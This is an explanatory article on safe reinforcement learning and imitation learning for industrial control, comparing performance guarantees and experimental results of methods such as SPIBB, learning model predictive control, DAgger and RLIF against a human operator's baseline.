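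Most of the logarithm comes from 2^|S|, which allows for an action leading to any of the 50 states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this factor by breaking each outcome into yes-or-no questions instead of estimating 50 probabilities together. The first question is whether the machine moved to state 1, the second is whether it moved to state 2 if it did not move to state 1, and so on. The records already contain the answers. SPIBB itself does not change, but it now needs fewer examples to guarantee the same floor.

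| | 50 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 55 million | 902 million |
| Bound with yes-or-no questions | 19 million | 27 million |

*Examples needed per action in a state, calculated from the formulas of Laroche and colleagues and Wienhöft and colleagues, with 4 actions and the settings above.*

A second version of their proof reduces the numbers further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still describe them as infeasible in practice.

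### What small thresholds achieve

In experiments, researchers tune the threshold N. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values from 5 to 20, and later studies used 3, 7 or 10. For the plant above, a threshold of 10 gives a slack of about 234 before subtracting the estimated gain. If returns lie between 0 and 1, as they did in Laroche and colleagues' tests of this size, the theorem guarantees nothing, and only experimental results support using small thresholds.

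Those tests used randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions. With a poor operator, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary offline learning did better, even in its worst repetitions. Caution mattered most with an operator close to the best policy, where only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of repetitions.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version, which the theorem does not cover, on a simulated helicopter with continuous states. The same state almost never recurs there, so they counted similar states instead. Ordinary offline learning performed significantly worse than the operator, which was a partly trained program. SPIBB improved the average return at every threshold of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

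According to *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024), which proves a bound for a related method, lowering the threshold allows a larger improvement but is less safe and gives less confidence in it. Laroche and colleagues chose their threshold by running the resulting policies thousands of times in simulation. An engineer with only records can't do this and so has no direct way to find the right value.

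*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so the learner can depart slightly from the operator's actions even where there are few examples. In experiments, this improved both average returns and safety. The method's main guarantee assumes that uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next, by a factor of less than 1/γ on average. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* shows that this assumption does not hold in general.

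For example, suppose an action leads to four equally likely states that the machine cannot reach in any other way, and the operator always does the same thing in each. Each of those states then has a quarter as many examples as the action, which doubles the uncertainty. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows it to increase by only about 5%.

### Shielding the learner from unsafe states

SPIBB's performance guarantee does not cover constraints such as the reactor's temperature limit. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined SPIBB with a *shield*, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

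The shield is built from the same records. For every possible transition, the method calculates a range that probably contains the true probability. It then calculates each action's risk of leading to an unsafe state before the task is complete. This calculation uses the least favourable probabilities in those ranges and assumes that the safest available actions follow. The shield removes any action whose risk is above a chosen limit, both from the operator's policy and from the learner's.

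The ranges are wide when there are few examples. If an action has never led directly to overheating in 10 examples, the probability that it will could still be as high as 43%, using the formula from Galesloot and colleagues at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such examples, the upper limit falls to about 4%. The ranges must be wider still to cover every transition at once.

With high probability, the true risk of every action the shield allows is within the limit. This guarantee holds only if engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and every state has at least one action that meets the limit. Galesloot and colleagues' calculation leaves out risks the learner has already taken, so a learner that repeatedly takes permitted risks can exceed the limit over a whole run.

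The shield also changes the performance floor, which becomes the score the operator would have earned with the shield in place. If the shield removes risky actions that earned the operator many points, the learner can meet the new floor and still score less than the operator did.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems: randomly generated ones, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Shielding usually helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. The risk limit was 1% in the maze but 20% in the other three problems. A reactor would need a far stricter limit than 20%.

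### Limiting how far the learner departs from the operator

*Conformal policy control* limits the average rate of constraint violations in a different way. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and a second policy that has been optimised for return. They mix the two by making the probability of each action proportional to

min(optimised policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability).

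Suppose the operator chooses valve setting A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the optimised policy chooses B 80% of the time. With β = 1, the mixed policy chooses B one third of the time. With β = 4, it chooses B two thirds of the time, and when β is 8 or higher, it matches the optimised policy.

The method uses the safe policy's records to choose β. It starts with a small value and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the resulting policy would violate the constraint. It then raises β as long as the estimate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, stays within the chosen limit. The average violation rate is provably at most that limit plus a term that depends on how much β could change if one record were different. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the importance-sampling weights because the exact ones take too long to compute.

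The optimised policy can come from any training method, but the safe policy must already meet the limit. If 2% of the operator's start-ups exceed the maximum allowed temperature, the operator cannot serve as the safe policy for a limit of 1%. The result does not guarantee a minimum return. It also holds only if the distribution of situations stays stable, but a new controller can change which states a plant reaches.

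None of the tests involved controlling a plant. In one, a model chose which examples to learn from in three tables of data, including one about robot-arm movements. In another, a language model designed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates biological molecule design. Without limits, more than 80% of its designs eventually broke the rules. Moderate limits reduced wasted designs and slightly improved the results. Prinster and colleagues used a related method that filters out doubtful claims in a third test, on medical question answering.

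### HOFLON's simulated plants

Durkin and colleagues' HOFLON, published in October 2025, is aimed directly at process plants. It trains two models on past runs. The first, a *critic*, predicts the score that will follow an action. It learns from the scores that actually followed in the records, which avoids building one estimate on another. The second measures how unusual a combination of state and action is. At every control step, HOFLON searches for the action with the highest value of

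predicted score − penalty for unusual actions − penalty for abrupt changes.

The first test was the start-up of a simulated polymerisation reactor. The controller had to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre while keeping the reactor near 350 K, by adjusting a chemical feed and the coolant temperature. Each run lasted 100 simulated hours, with an action every 30 minutes.

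Durkin and colleagues generated 100 runs with a simple automatic controller whose settings they varied at random. None of the data came from people, although the paper begins with retiring operators. Some runs settled quickly, while others were slow or oscillated. The researchers then ran HOFLON and implicit Q-learning 100 times each.

| Controller | Concentration error | Temperature error | Total score |
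|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers | 0.222 | 0.006 | 10,135 ± 1,561 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.242 | 0.004 | 10,583 ± 86 |
| HOFLON | 0.187 | 0.003 | 13,044 ± 139 |

*Mean scaled errors, and mean scores with standard deviations, for the polymerisation start-up, from Durkin and colleagues.*

HOFLON scored about 29% more than the logged controllers and was far more consistent. It is less clear whether implicit Q-learning beat the logged controllers, because Durkin and colleagues rank it below them on total score in their discussion, but their table gives it the higher mean.

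In the second test, a simulated paper machine switched from a light paper to a heavier one with more ash. The controller adjusted four inputs to regulate the paper's weight, ash content and moisture. The data again came from 100 runs of randomly tuned automatic controllers. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the logged controllers and implicit Q-learning, but was slightly worse on weight. Durkin and colleagues report a substantially higher total score for HOFLON, but the size of the gain is uncertain because their table lists the same scores for the other two controllers as in the polymerisation test.

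They also claim that HOFLON's average beats the best run in the records in both tests, but they don't report the best run's score. If the polymerisation scores followed a bell curve, we would expect the best of 100 logged runs to score about 14,000, which is more than HOFLON's average. The best run could have scored lower if the distribution was skewed, so the claim may still be right. Neither test included a well-tuned conventional controller, which would have been harder to beat than randomly tuned ones.

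HOFLON has no formal guarantee of minimum performance. If all the records came from one policy and the critic were exact, always choosing the action with the highest predicted score would do at least as well as that policy, by the performance difference lemma. But the records come from many differently tuned controllers, and the critic makes errors. The penalty for unusual actions makes the learner less likely to choose actions that the critic overrates, but does not rule this out, as Durkin and colleagues acknowledge.

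### Warehouse managers' decisions

The best evidence from records of human decisions comes from Amazon sorting facilities, where managers move workers between stations to prevent bottlenecks. In *Learning to Staff*, Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 31,366 shifts. They tested three policies on 8,228 other shifts, using two simulators also trained on data. Plain cloning imitated every decision. Fine-tuned cloning continued training on the highest-scoring shifts. *Offline actor-critic* gave more weight to decisions that led to better results than expected, while staying close to the managers' behaviour.

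| Policy | Gain in throughput over replayed human decisions |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 2.1% |
| Offline actor-critic | 2.4% |

*Results from Kujanpää and colleagues.*

Kujanpää and colleagues warn that these gains do not show that the policies outperform managers in reality. The managers were responding to events in the real warehouse, so their recorded decisions stay the same when a simulated shift develops differently, while a learned policy can adapt. One simulator was also off by 15.8% on total throughput, far more than the gains in the table.

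Plain cloning gained 1.6% without any information about which decisions were better. Some of that gain could come from the clean-up effect and some from the unfair comparison. Plain cloning is a better baseline because it can also adapt to the simulator. Compared with it, fine-tuning gained about 0.5 percentage points and actor-critic about 0.8. Kujanpää and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the ranking could change with another training run.

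They still prefer fine-tuned cloning as a starting point for real use because it trained more stably than actor-critic and did better in preliminary tests on unfamiliar states. They aim to bring every site up to the level of the best performers, with managers free to change or reject the suggestions.

### Evidence from working plants

The experiments with SPIBB, shielding, HOFLON and warehouse staffing all took place in simulation. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes several obstacles to using reinforcement learning in plants. Collecting data is expensive, and standard methods do not guarantee that a plant will remain stable or settle exactly at its target. Many methods also satisfy constraints only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems.

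The number of state variables is another obstacle. A distillation column can have hundreds, according to Bloor and colleagues. Dividing each variable into "low" and "high" gives 1,024 states for ten variables and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. No plant could record enough examples for a method that counts each of those 10³⁰ states separately.

Durkin and colleagues suggest first running a learner in the background of a working plant, logging the actions it would have taken while the existing controller stays in charge. Engineers could then look for proposed actions that are unsafe or consistently different from the existing controller's. This can reveal bad proposals before they do harm, but it cannot measure the return the learner would have achieved.

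The real-plant results that Durkin and colleagues cite come mainly from controllers that plan with a model of the process. In polyethylene plants, these controllers made product changes 25–50% faster, with less scrap and about 7% more output. Paper mills reported changes about 30% faster.

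## What does a model of the machine add to the guarantee?

The controllers that achieved those faster product changes use a model of the plant to predict what each action will do. SPIBB had to learn the effects of actions from the records, which is why its guarantee required millions of examples. With an exact model, a single recorded run can be enough to guarantee that no later run performs worse.

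### Planning a few steps ahead

In *model predictive control*, the controller measures the machine's state and uses a model to compare possible sequences of actions over the next N steps, the *planning horizon*. It chooses the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies the constraints, takes only the first action, then measures and plans again. Cost is whatever the engineer wants to minimise, such as time or energy, so a lower cost means a higher return.

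A short plan can lead to trouble just after it ends. For example, heating the reactor hard for ten minutes may look good even if no amount of coolant could then keep the temperature below its limit in the eleventh. Engineers therefore require each plan to end in a state from which the machine can safely complete the task, and they add the cost of completing it from there. Rosolia, Lian and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties* that all such states and their lowest remaining costs are hard to compute. An operator's successful run supplies some of these states.

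### Starting from one safe run

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, turned this idea into *learning model predictive control* (LMPC). It works as follows:

1. The operator completes the task once without violating a constraint, however inefficiently.
2. The controller stores every state from that run with its remaining cost, which is the cost from there to the end.
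3. In the next run, the controller considers only plans that satisfy the constraints and end in a stored state. It picks the one with the lowest total, meaning the cost of the N planned steps plus the remaining cost of the state where they end.
4. It takes the first action and plans again.
5. After the run, it adds the new states to the store. If a state comes up in several runs, it keeps the lowest remaining cost.

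Suppose a cart carries parts across a factory floor from point S to point G. Each move costs 1, and the controller plans two moves ahead. The operator took a detour of seven moves through A, B, C, D, E and F. The controller's map also shows two passages that the operator didn't use, B–X–E and S–Y–X.

| Run | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | S A B C D E F G | 7 |
| First learned run | S A B X E F G | 6 |
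| Second learned run | S Y X E F G | 5 |
| Third learned run | S Y X E F G | 5 |

*An invented example of LMPC.*

In the first learned run, the controller reaches B, where the recorded route has a remaining cost of 5. Going through X to E costs 2 and the remaining cost from E is 2, so the controller takes this shortcut for a total of 4. It could not have used Y at the start of this run, because the plan S–Y–X ends at X, which was not yet in the store. By the second run, X is in the store with a remaining cost of 3, so the plan through Y has a total cost of 5, compared with 6 for the plan through A.

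### Why later runs never cost more

The first part of the proof shows that the controller always has a valid plan:

- At the start of a run, the first N steps of the previous run are a valid plan. They begin in the same state, satisfy the constraints and end in a stored state.
- Suppose the controller has a valid plan and takes its first action. The model is exact, so the machine moves to the predicted state, and the other N − 1 actions still lead to a stored state. Repeating the action recorded there leads to the next stored state. Together, these N actions make a new valid plan.
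- The same argument applies at every later step.

The second part concerns cost:

- The first N steps of the previous run, followed by the rest of that run, cost exactly what that run cost. The controller picks the plan with the lowest total, so its first plan costs no more than the previous run.
- After each action, the controller could continue with the old plan and then follow the cheapest recorded run from its final state. The total for doing so is the old total minus the cost of the action just taken. The new plan is at least as cheap, so the cost so far plus the total of the current plan never rises.
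- At the goal there is nothing left to pay, so the whole run costs no more than its first plan.

Therefore

cost of previous run ≥ total of first plan ≥ cost of new run.

By repeating this argument, we find that no learned run has a higher cost than the operator's. This guarantee has no slack and holds with certainty for every run, not only on average. Every run also satisfies the constraints. If the engineer stores several safe runs from the same starting state, the cost of the first learned run is no higher than the lowest cost among them, whereas a perfect copy of the operator would only match the operator's average.

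### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the following:

- The model predicts the next state exactly, the controller can measure the current state, and there are no random disturbances. With disturbances, Rosolia and Borrelli warn, "all the guarantees are lost".
- Every run has the same starting state, goal, costs and constraints.
- At least one recorded run satisfies the constraints and reaches the goal.
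- The machine can stay at the goal at no cost, and every step away from it costs something.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. A small disturbance can move the machine away from the predicted state, and the rest of the old plan may then miss the stored state.

The requirement for a safe run is often easier to meet. Rosolia and Borrelli point out that a race car can provide one by following the track very slowly. At Texas City, the one start-up that stayed within the level and pressure limits could have served as the first run, if those were the only constraints. But the refinery would also have needed an exact model of the tower and a working level indicator.

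Rosolia and Borrelli tested LMPC on a simulated car that had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a set point as quickly as possible. The first run came from a brute-force search and took 39 steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, after which the controller stopped improving. Another version, which had to estimate the car's maximum acceleration while driving, also ended with a 16-step route.

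### Where improvement can stop

Suppose the factory floor also has a passage S–P–Q–G, which takes three moves. A controller that plans two moves ahead never finds it, because the plan S–P–Q doesn't end in a stored state. It keeps taking five moves, which is better than the operator but worse than the best route. A controller that plans three moves ahead finds the passage in its first run.

Rosolia and colleagues studied linear machines without disturbances, where the cost is a quadratic function of the state and action. They proved that the cost falls in every run until it reaches the optimum, provided that over each stretch of N − 1 steps, the equations of motion and the limits that the path touches are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. Engineers can check this condition once the cost stops falling and use the result to choose a planning horizon. On one linear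 problem, Rosolia and Borrelli's controller cut the cost from 57.20 to 49.93 in its first run and had reached the optimum of 49.92 by the ninth.

For other machines, the controller may settle on a route that no small change can improve, even if a very different route would be better. Planning also takes more computation, because the controller has to choose among separate stored states. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) simplifies planning for linear machines with convex constraints, where a plan can safely end at any weighted average of stored states. This shortcut can fail when there are obstacles, because the midpoint between states on opposite sides of an obstacle may be inside it.

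### Random disturbances

*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to nonlinear machines with random disturbances. Its controller plans how to respond to disturbances instead of fixing its actions in advance. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the store whatever disturbances occur. The store now contains every state that earlier controllers could have reached. The expected cost then never rises from one version of the controller to the next, although an unlucky run can have a higher cost than the one before.

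The engineer still needs an exact model of the machine, and must also know the distribution and maximum size of the disturbances. One safe run from the operator is no longer enough, because the starting policy has to satisfy the constraints under every possible disturbance.

The proof does not cover the approximations that Thananjeyan and colleagues used in their experiments. Because no one can record every state that a policy might reach, they ran each controller five times and treated any state close enough to a recorded one as safe. They also searched for plans by random sampling, with large penalties for violating constraints.

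The two simulated tasks were moving an object around an obstacle and reaching past another obstacle with a seven-jointed arm. The score was the number of steps before reaching the goal, up to a maximum of 50, so lower was better. Demonstrations by deliberately poor programs averaged 42.58 steps on the first task and 37.77 on the second. The learner reduced these averages to about 20 and 18 without violating a constraint.

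ABC-LMPC can also gradually extend the range of starting states. After each round, the controller makes short trips that leave the store and must return to it, and later runs can start from states along those trips. With demonstrations that began 25 units from the goal, the controller learned within 16 rounds to start from 70 units away. Without this extension, 30 rounds were not enough. The same technique let a controller learn to swing up a pendulum without demonstrations.

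In *SIT-LMPC*, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026) argue that ABC-LMPC's large fixed penalty makes the controller too cautious. Their controller tries many penalty sizes in parallel and, among the resulting plans that satisfy the constraints, uses the one that scores best on the task objective. If no plan satisfies them, it uses the one with the smallest violation, so it can still break a constraint. The controller ran more than 100 times per second on a small off-road vehicle. Zang and colleagues suggest safe human demonstrations as one source for the first runs.

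### Learning the model from a safe starting policy

Without an accurate model, the learner has to build one while it controls the machine. Two methods published in 2026 do this by starting from a policy that is already safe. Both measure safety by a separate quantity, such as the number of minutes above a warning temperature, and limit its average total per run.

The first is SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far. Before each action, it adds the safety cost already incurred in the run to a pessimistic estimate of what the starting policy would incur after that action. The learner acts if the total is below the limit, and the starting policy acts otherwise.

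Suppose a reactor start-up may spend at most 10 minutes above the warning temperature on average, and the current one has already spent 4. If the starting policy would add 5 minutes after the learner's proposed action, the total is 9 and the learner may proceed. If it would add 7, the total is 11 and the starting policy takes over. The paper's calculation also gives slightly less weight to later steps.

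The safety proof requires a starting policy that meets the limit under every model the engineer initially considers plausible. From every state, this policy's average safety cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. The machine's response must be smooth, with known bounds, and the disturbances must be normally distributed. If these conditions hold, then with high probability the average safety cost stays within the limit in every round of learning.

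Wendl and colleagues also proved that the learner's total regret against the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its average return therefore approaches that of the best safe policy, but it can still earn less than the starting policy in early rounds. LMPC prevents this, but only because it has an exact model from the beginning.

SOOPER stayed within the safety limits on five simulated tasks where the starting policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER about doubled the starting policy's reward and met the safety limit throughout. The car's starting policy also came from a simulator, so the test doesn't show how well SOOPER would work with a policy copied from a person.

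### Checking a policy against many models

The second method, SBSRL, samples many possible models and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter safety limit in all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer has an initial model with a known error bound, and that at least one policy stays below the safety limit by some margin under every model within that bound.

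If the method draws enough models, at least one of them is probably close to the real machine. The number required is roughly

log(1/δ) × exp(c × number of state variables),

where c depends on the initial model's possible error and on how close a match the engineer wants. With δ = 0.05 and c = 2, a machine with five state variables needs about 66,000 models, and one with ten needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

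Each round's policy must also collect a minimum amount of information about the machine. Learning stops when no policy that passes the safety check would collect that much. With high probability, every round meets the safety limit on average, and the final policy's return is within a chosen tolerance of the best return among reachable safe policies. A policy is reachable if gradual changes can lead to it from a safe starting policy without coming too close to the limit. The learner may therefore miss a better policy that it could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

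If the starting policy has a large enough safety margin, it also belongs to this group. The final policy then meets a performance floor relative to the starting policy, but policies used during learning may fall below it.

On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL met the safety limit in every round, but a version that checked only the average model did not. Vignola and colleagues also trained a starting policy on recorded drives of a real race car, then used SBSRL to improve it on the car. In three repetitions, the reward rose and the average energy lost in collisions with the tyres stayed within the safety limit. Because the limit applied to the average, the car could sometimes hit the tyres even under a policy that met it.

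## What changes when the learner practises under the operator's supervision?

The race car controllers in the previous section practised on the real machine, with learned models as the safeguard. An operator can also supervise practice. The learner controls the machine, and the operator shows the learner what to do in the states its mistakes lead to. Recordings made in advance rarely contain those states.

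### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. The operator completes some runs, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy controls the machine. For each state it reaches, the operator gives the action they would have taken.
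3. The engineer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the earlier reactor example, a learner opened the coolant valve too late and reached temperatures that the records did not cover. With DAgger, the operator would label those hot states, and the next policy could learn to cool the reactor from there.

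The guarantee depends on how well the operator could rescue a run. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the operator then takes over until the end. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Now imagine that the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the operator controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes a single action. If that action matches the operator's, the expected score stays the same, and otherwise it falls by at most u. Adding up these changes over all H steps gives

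J(operator) − J(learner) ≤ uHε.

With u = 1 point and an error rate of 0.1%, the reactor learner loses at most 0.2 points per start-up, compared with 20 under the H²ε bound for behaviour cloning. If one wrong action can lose all 100 points even with the operator's help, the limit is again 20 points. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that u is often not small in tasks with serious risks.

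The two bounds also measure ε in different states. A low error rate on the operator's runs is easier to achieve than one on the learner's, because each new policy can reach states that no earlier policy did. The full bound therefore has a regret term. Let ε_N be the error rate of the one policy in the class that best fits the data from all N rounds, and let ρ_N be how much worse the policies from the successive rounds did on average. At least one of those policies satisfies

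J(operator) − J(learner) ≤ uH × (ε_N + ρ_N),

plus smaller terms for the limited number of runs. Here regret counts prediction errors, not lost return. For common training losses, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the number of rounds needed grows with uH. A ρ_N of 0.05% would add 0.1 points to the reactor's possible loss.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space. A policy cloned from the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger and one lap of practice per round, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15.

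### Why the operator is still the ceiling

DAgger reduces the penalty for long runs but keeps the operator's faults. A learner that matched every label would average 70 points on the reactor, the same as its operator. If the operator always opens a valve late, every round of labels will show the valve opening late. Choosing the most frequent action can still remove random slips, but the labels contain no evidence that any action is better than the operator's usual one.

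Labelling is also awkward for operators, who have to say how they would steer while the learner drives. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this as often unnatural when timing matters. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the operator watches and takes over when the learner goes wrong, and the learner trains on the operator's actions during these takeovers. This is easier for the operator, but the learner is still trained to imitate them.

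### Learning from how the operator finishes the run

Labels also leave out how serious each mistake is. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps going straight, which is easy to predict. A learner that counts all disagreements with the expert equally may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

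AggreVaTe measures how an action affects the score. The learner controls the machine up to a random step and tries one action, then the operator finishes the run. The score from that action onward is an estimate of Q(s, a), the average score if the learner takes action a in state s and the operator then continues. The learner chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the reactor's operator always opens a valve at step 50 and averages 70 points. If the learner opens it at step 40 and the operator finishes those runs with an average of 74, the learner can adopt the earlier opening, even though no operator demonstrated it. By the performance difference lemma, a learner with exact estimates does at least as well as the operator from every state.

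AggreVaTe gets only one score from a 200-step start-up, while DAgger gets 200 labels, and someone has to allow AggreVaTe's trial actions on a live plant. AggreVaTe can also miss an improvement that the operator cannot complete. If faster heating helps only with a cooling pattern that the operator never uses, faster heating will score poorly in the operator's runs.

An operator who is much better than the learner causes the opposite problem. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road quickly, so that road gets the better estimate, but no policy in the learner's class can stay on it. The learner may take the short road and eventually fall, even though it could have driven the long one safely.

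### Combining several operators

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, extend this idea to several operators with a method called MAMBA. Let V_k(s) be operator k's average score from state s to the end of the run. The learner is compared with

f(s) = the highest of V₁(s), V₂(s), …, V_K(s).

Always following the operator with the highest value in the current state does at least as well as every operator from every state. MAMBA instead aims for the action with the highest immediate score plus the average of f in the next state. This also does at least as well as every operator, and it can improve on a single operator, whereas following the best one cannot. Over N rounds,

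average J(learner) = average f(starting state) + gain − class error − regret / N.

The gain comes from looking one step ahead and is never negative. The class error is the performance the learner loses if its policy class does not contain the improved policy.

Suppose half of the reactor's start-ups use clean feed and half use dirty feed. The day operator averages 75 points with clean feed and 60 with dirty feed, and the night operator averages 65 and 72. The night operator has the better overall average, 68.5, but f averages (75 + 72) / 2 = 73.5. With a gain of 4 points, a class error of 2 and an average regret of 1, the learner averages 73.5 + 4 - 2 - 1 = 74.5.

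MAMBA needs scores, but it doesn't need to see the operators' actions. The operators' value functions aren't known in advance, as *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) notes, so MAMBA estimates them by handing control to a randomly chosen operator partway through each run. If an estimate is too high in some states, the learner can choose actions there that are worse than any operator's.

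### Treating a takeover as a penalty

Many tasks have no score to learn from, but the learner can use the operator's takeovers instead, because an operator who takes over has usually seen something wrong. In RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), the learner's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and everything else gets 0. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that causes few takeovers. The operator has to notice mistakes but doesn't have to correct them well.

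Luo and colleagues model the operator's decision with a *reference policy*, which represents their judgement and may be better than their own control. The operator usually takes over, for example 95% of the time, when their own action is better than the learner's by more than some margin according to this judgement. Otherwise, they take over only 5% of the time. For a learner that minimises takeovers, the guarantee is

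J(learner) ≥ the higher of J(operator) and J(reference) − margin × disagreement rate / (1 − γ).

The disagreement rate is the share of the learner's steps on which it differs from the operator, or the share on which it differs from the reference policy, whichever is larger. The theorem also assumes that neither the operator's policy nor the reference policy would prompt any takeovers other than the random ones.

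Suppose the reactor's operator averages 70 points but has the judgement of someone who averages 85. With a margin of 0.1 points, a disagreement rate of 50% and 200 effective steps, the floor is 85 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 200) = 75. But the disagreement rate isn't fixed in advance. An exact copy of the operator would cause no more takeovers than a better policy, and it would average 70. Under the theorem, the learner may therefore outperform the operator, but isn't guaranteed to.

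In simulation, Luo and colleagues used programs of varying skill as operators. A separate value estimate decided when these programs took over.

| Task | Operator | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
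| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

*Scores on a scale where a strong reference controller gets 100, from Luo and colleagues.*

RLIF far outperformed the poor operators but only roughly matched the good one. Its advantage depended on well-judged takeovers, and performance fell when the researchers made the value estimate worse. A real person may be bad at judging when to take over as well as at operating.

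Luo and colleagues also had a person use a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds totalling 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in every test. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

### Taking over only when it raises the score

If scores are available, a program can decide when the operator should take over. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a cautious operator who stays behind a slow car. If the operator takes over whenever the learner acts differently, the learner never gets to overtake. Their method, TS2C, hands over control only when the learner's action would lower the operator's expected future score by more than a set tolerance. The shared controller, meaning the learner plus the operator's takeovers, then satisfies

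J(shared) ≥ J(operator) − (1 − β) × tolerance / (1 − γ).

Here β is the operator's share of control, weighted towards states where the two policies differ most. With a tolerance of 0.02 points, a β of 25% and 200 effective steps, the slack for the reactor is 3 points, so the shared controller averages at least 67 points. There is no upper limit, so the shared controller can do better than the operator.

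This floor applies only while the learner practises under supervision. Until the first takeover in a run, the learner alone would do exactly what the shared controller does. If takeovers still occur in 10% of start-ups, and each of those runs could lose all 100 points without the operator, the learner's average score alone can be up to 10 points lower. TS2C therefore penalises the learner for actions that lead to takeovers, much as RLIF does.

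The theorem also assumes exact values, whereas TS2C learns them from practice runs by the operator. It trains several networks and gives the operator control if their estimates differ too much. In a driving simulator, the operators were programs of high, medium and low skill, and learners trained with each reached similar scores on 50 road scenes they had not practised on. A method that gave the operator control whenever its action differed from the learner's did much worse with the weaker operators.

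### Recent results on robots

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) tested HG-DAgger on six real and two simulated tasks. On the real robots, the operator held motorised copies of the robot's arms, which followed the policy's movements until the operator touched a grip to take over. Each policy was first trained on demonstrations and then went through four rounds of 25 supervised runs. The comparison policies were trained with 100 extra demonstrations instead of the supervised runs.

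| Task | Starting policy | 100 extra demonstrations | 100 supervised runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Packing books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

*Success without human help, from Ai and colleagues. Each figure for a single task comes from 25 trials.*

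On the simulated tasks, most of the gain came from having corrections at all, rather than from updating the policy between rounds. When all 100 supervised runs were collected with the starting policy, the success rate was 89% on one task and 80% on the other. Updating the policy between rounds raised these rates to 93% and 90%. On the first task, training on everything the robot did, including its own mistakes, reduced success from 93% to 11%.

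Ai and colleagues also had three people with different levels of experience each supervise three rounds of mug hanging. The share of running time spent under human control, counted over all rounds so far, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. If the rounds were equally long, the operators controlled the robot for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds.

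The decline is consistent with an improving policy, but the operators may also have become more tolerant or quicker at corrections. The figures exclude the time operators spent watching. The study did not compare the robot's success with the operators' own.

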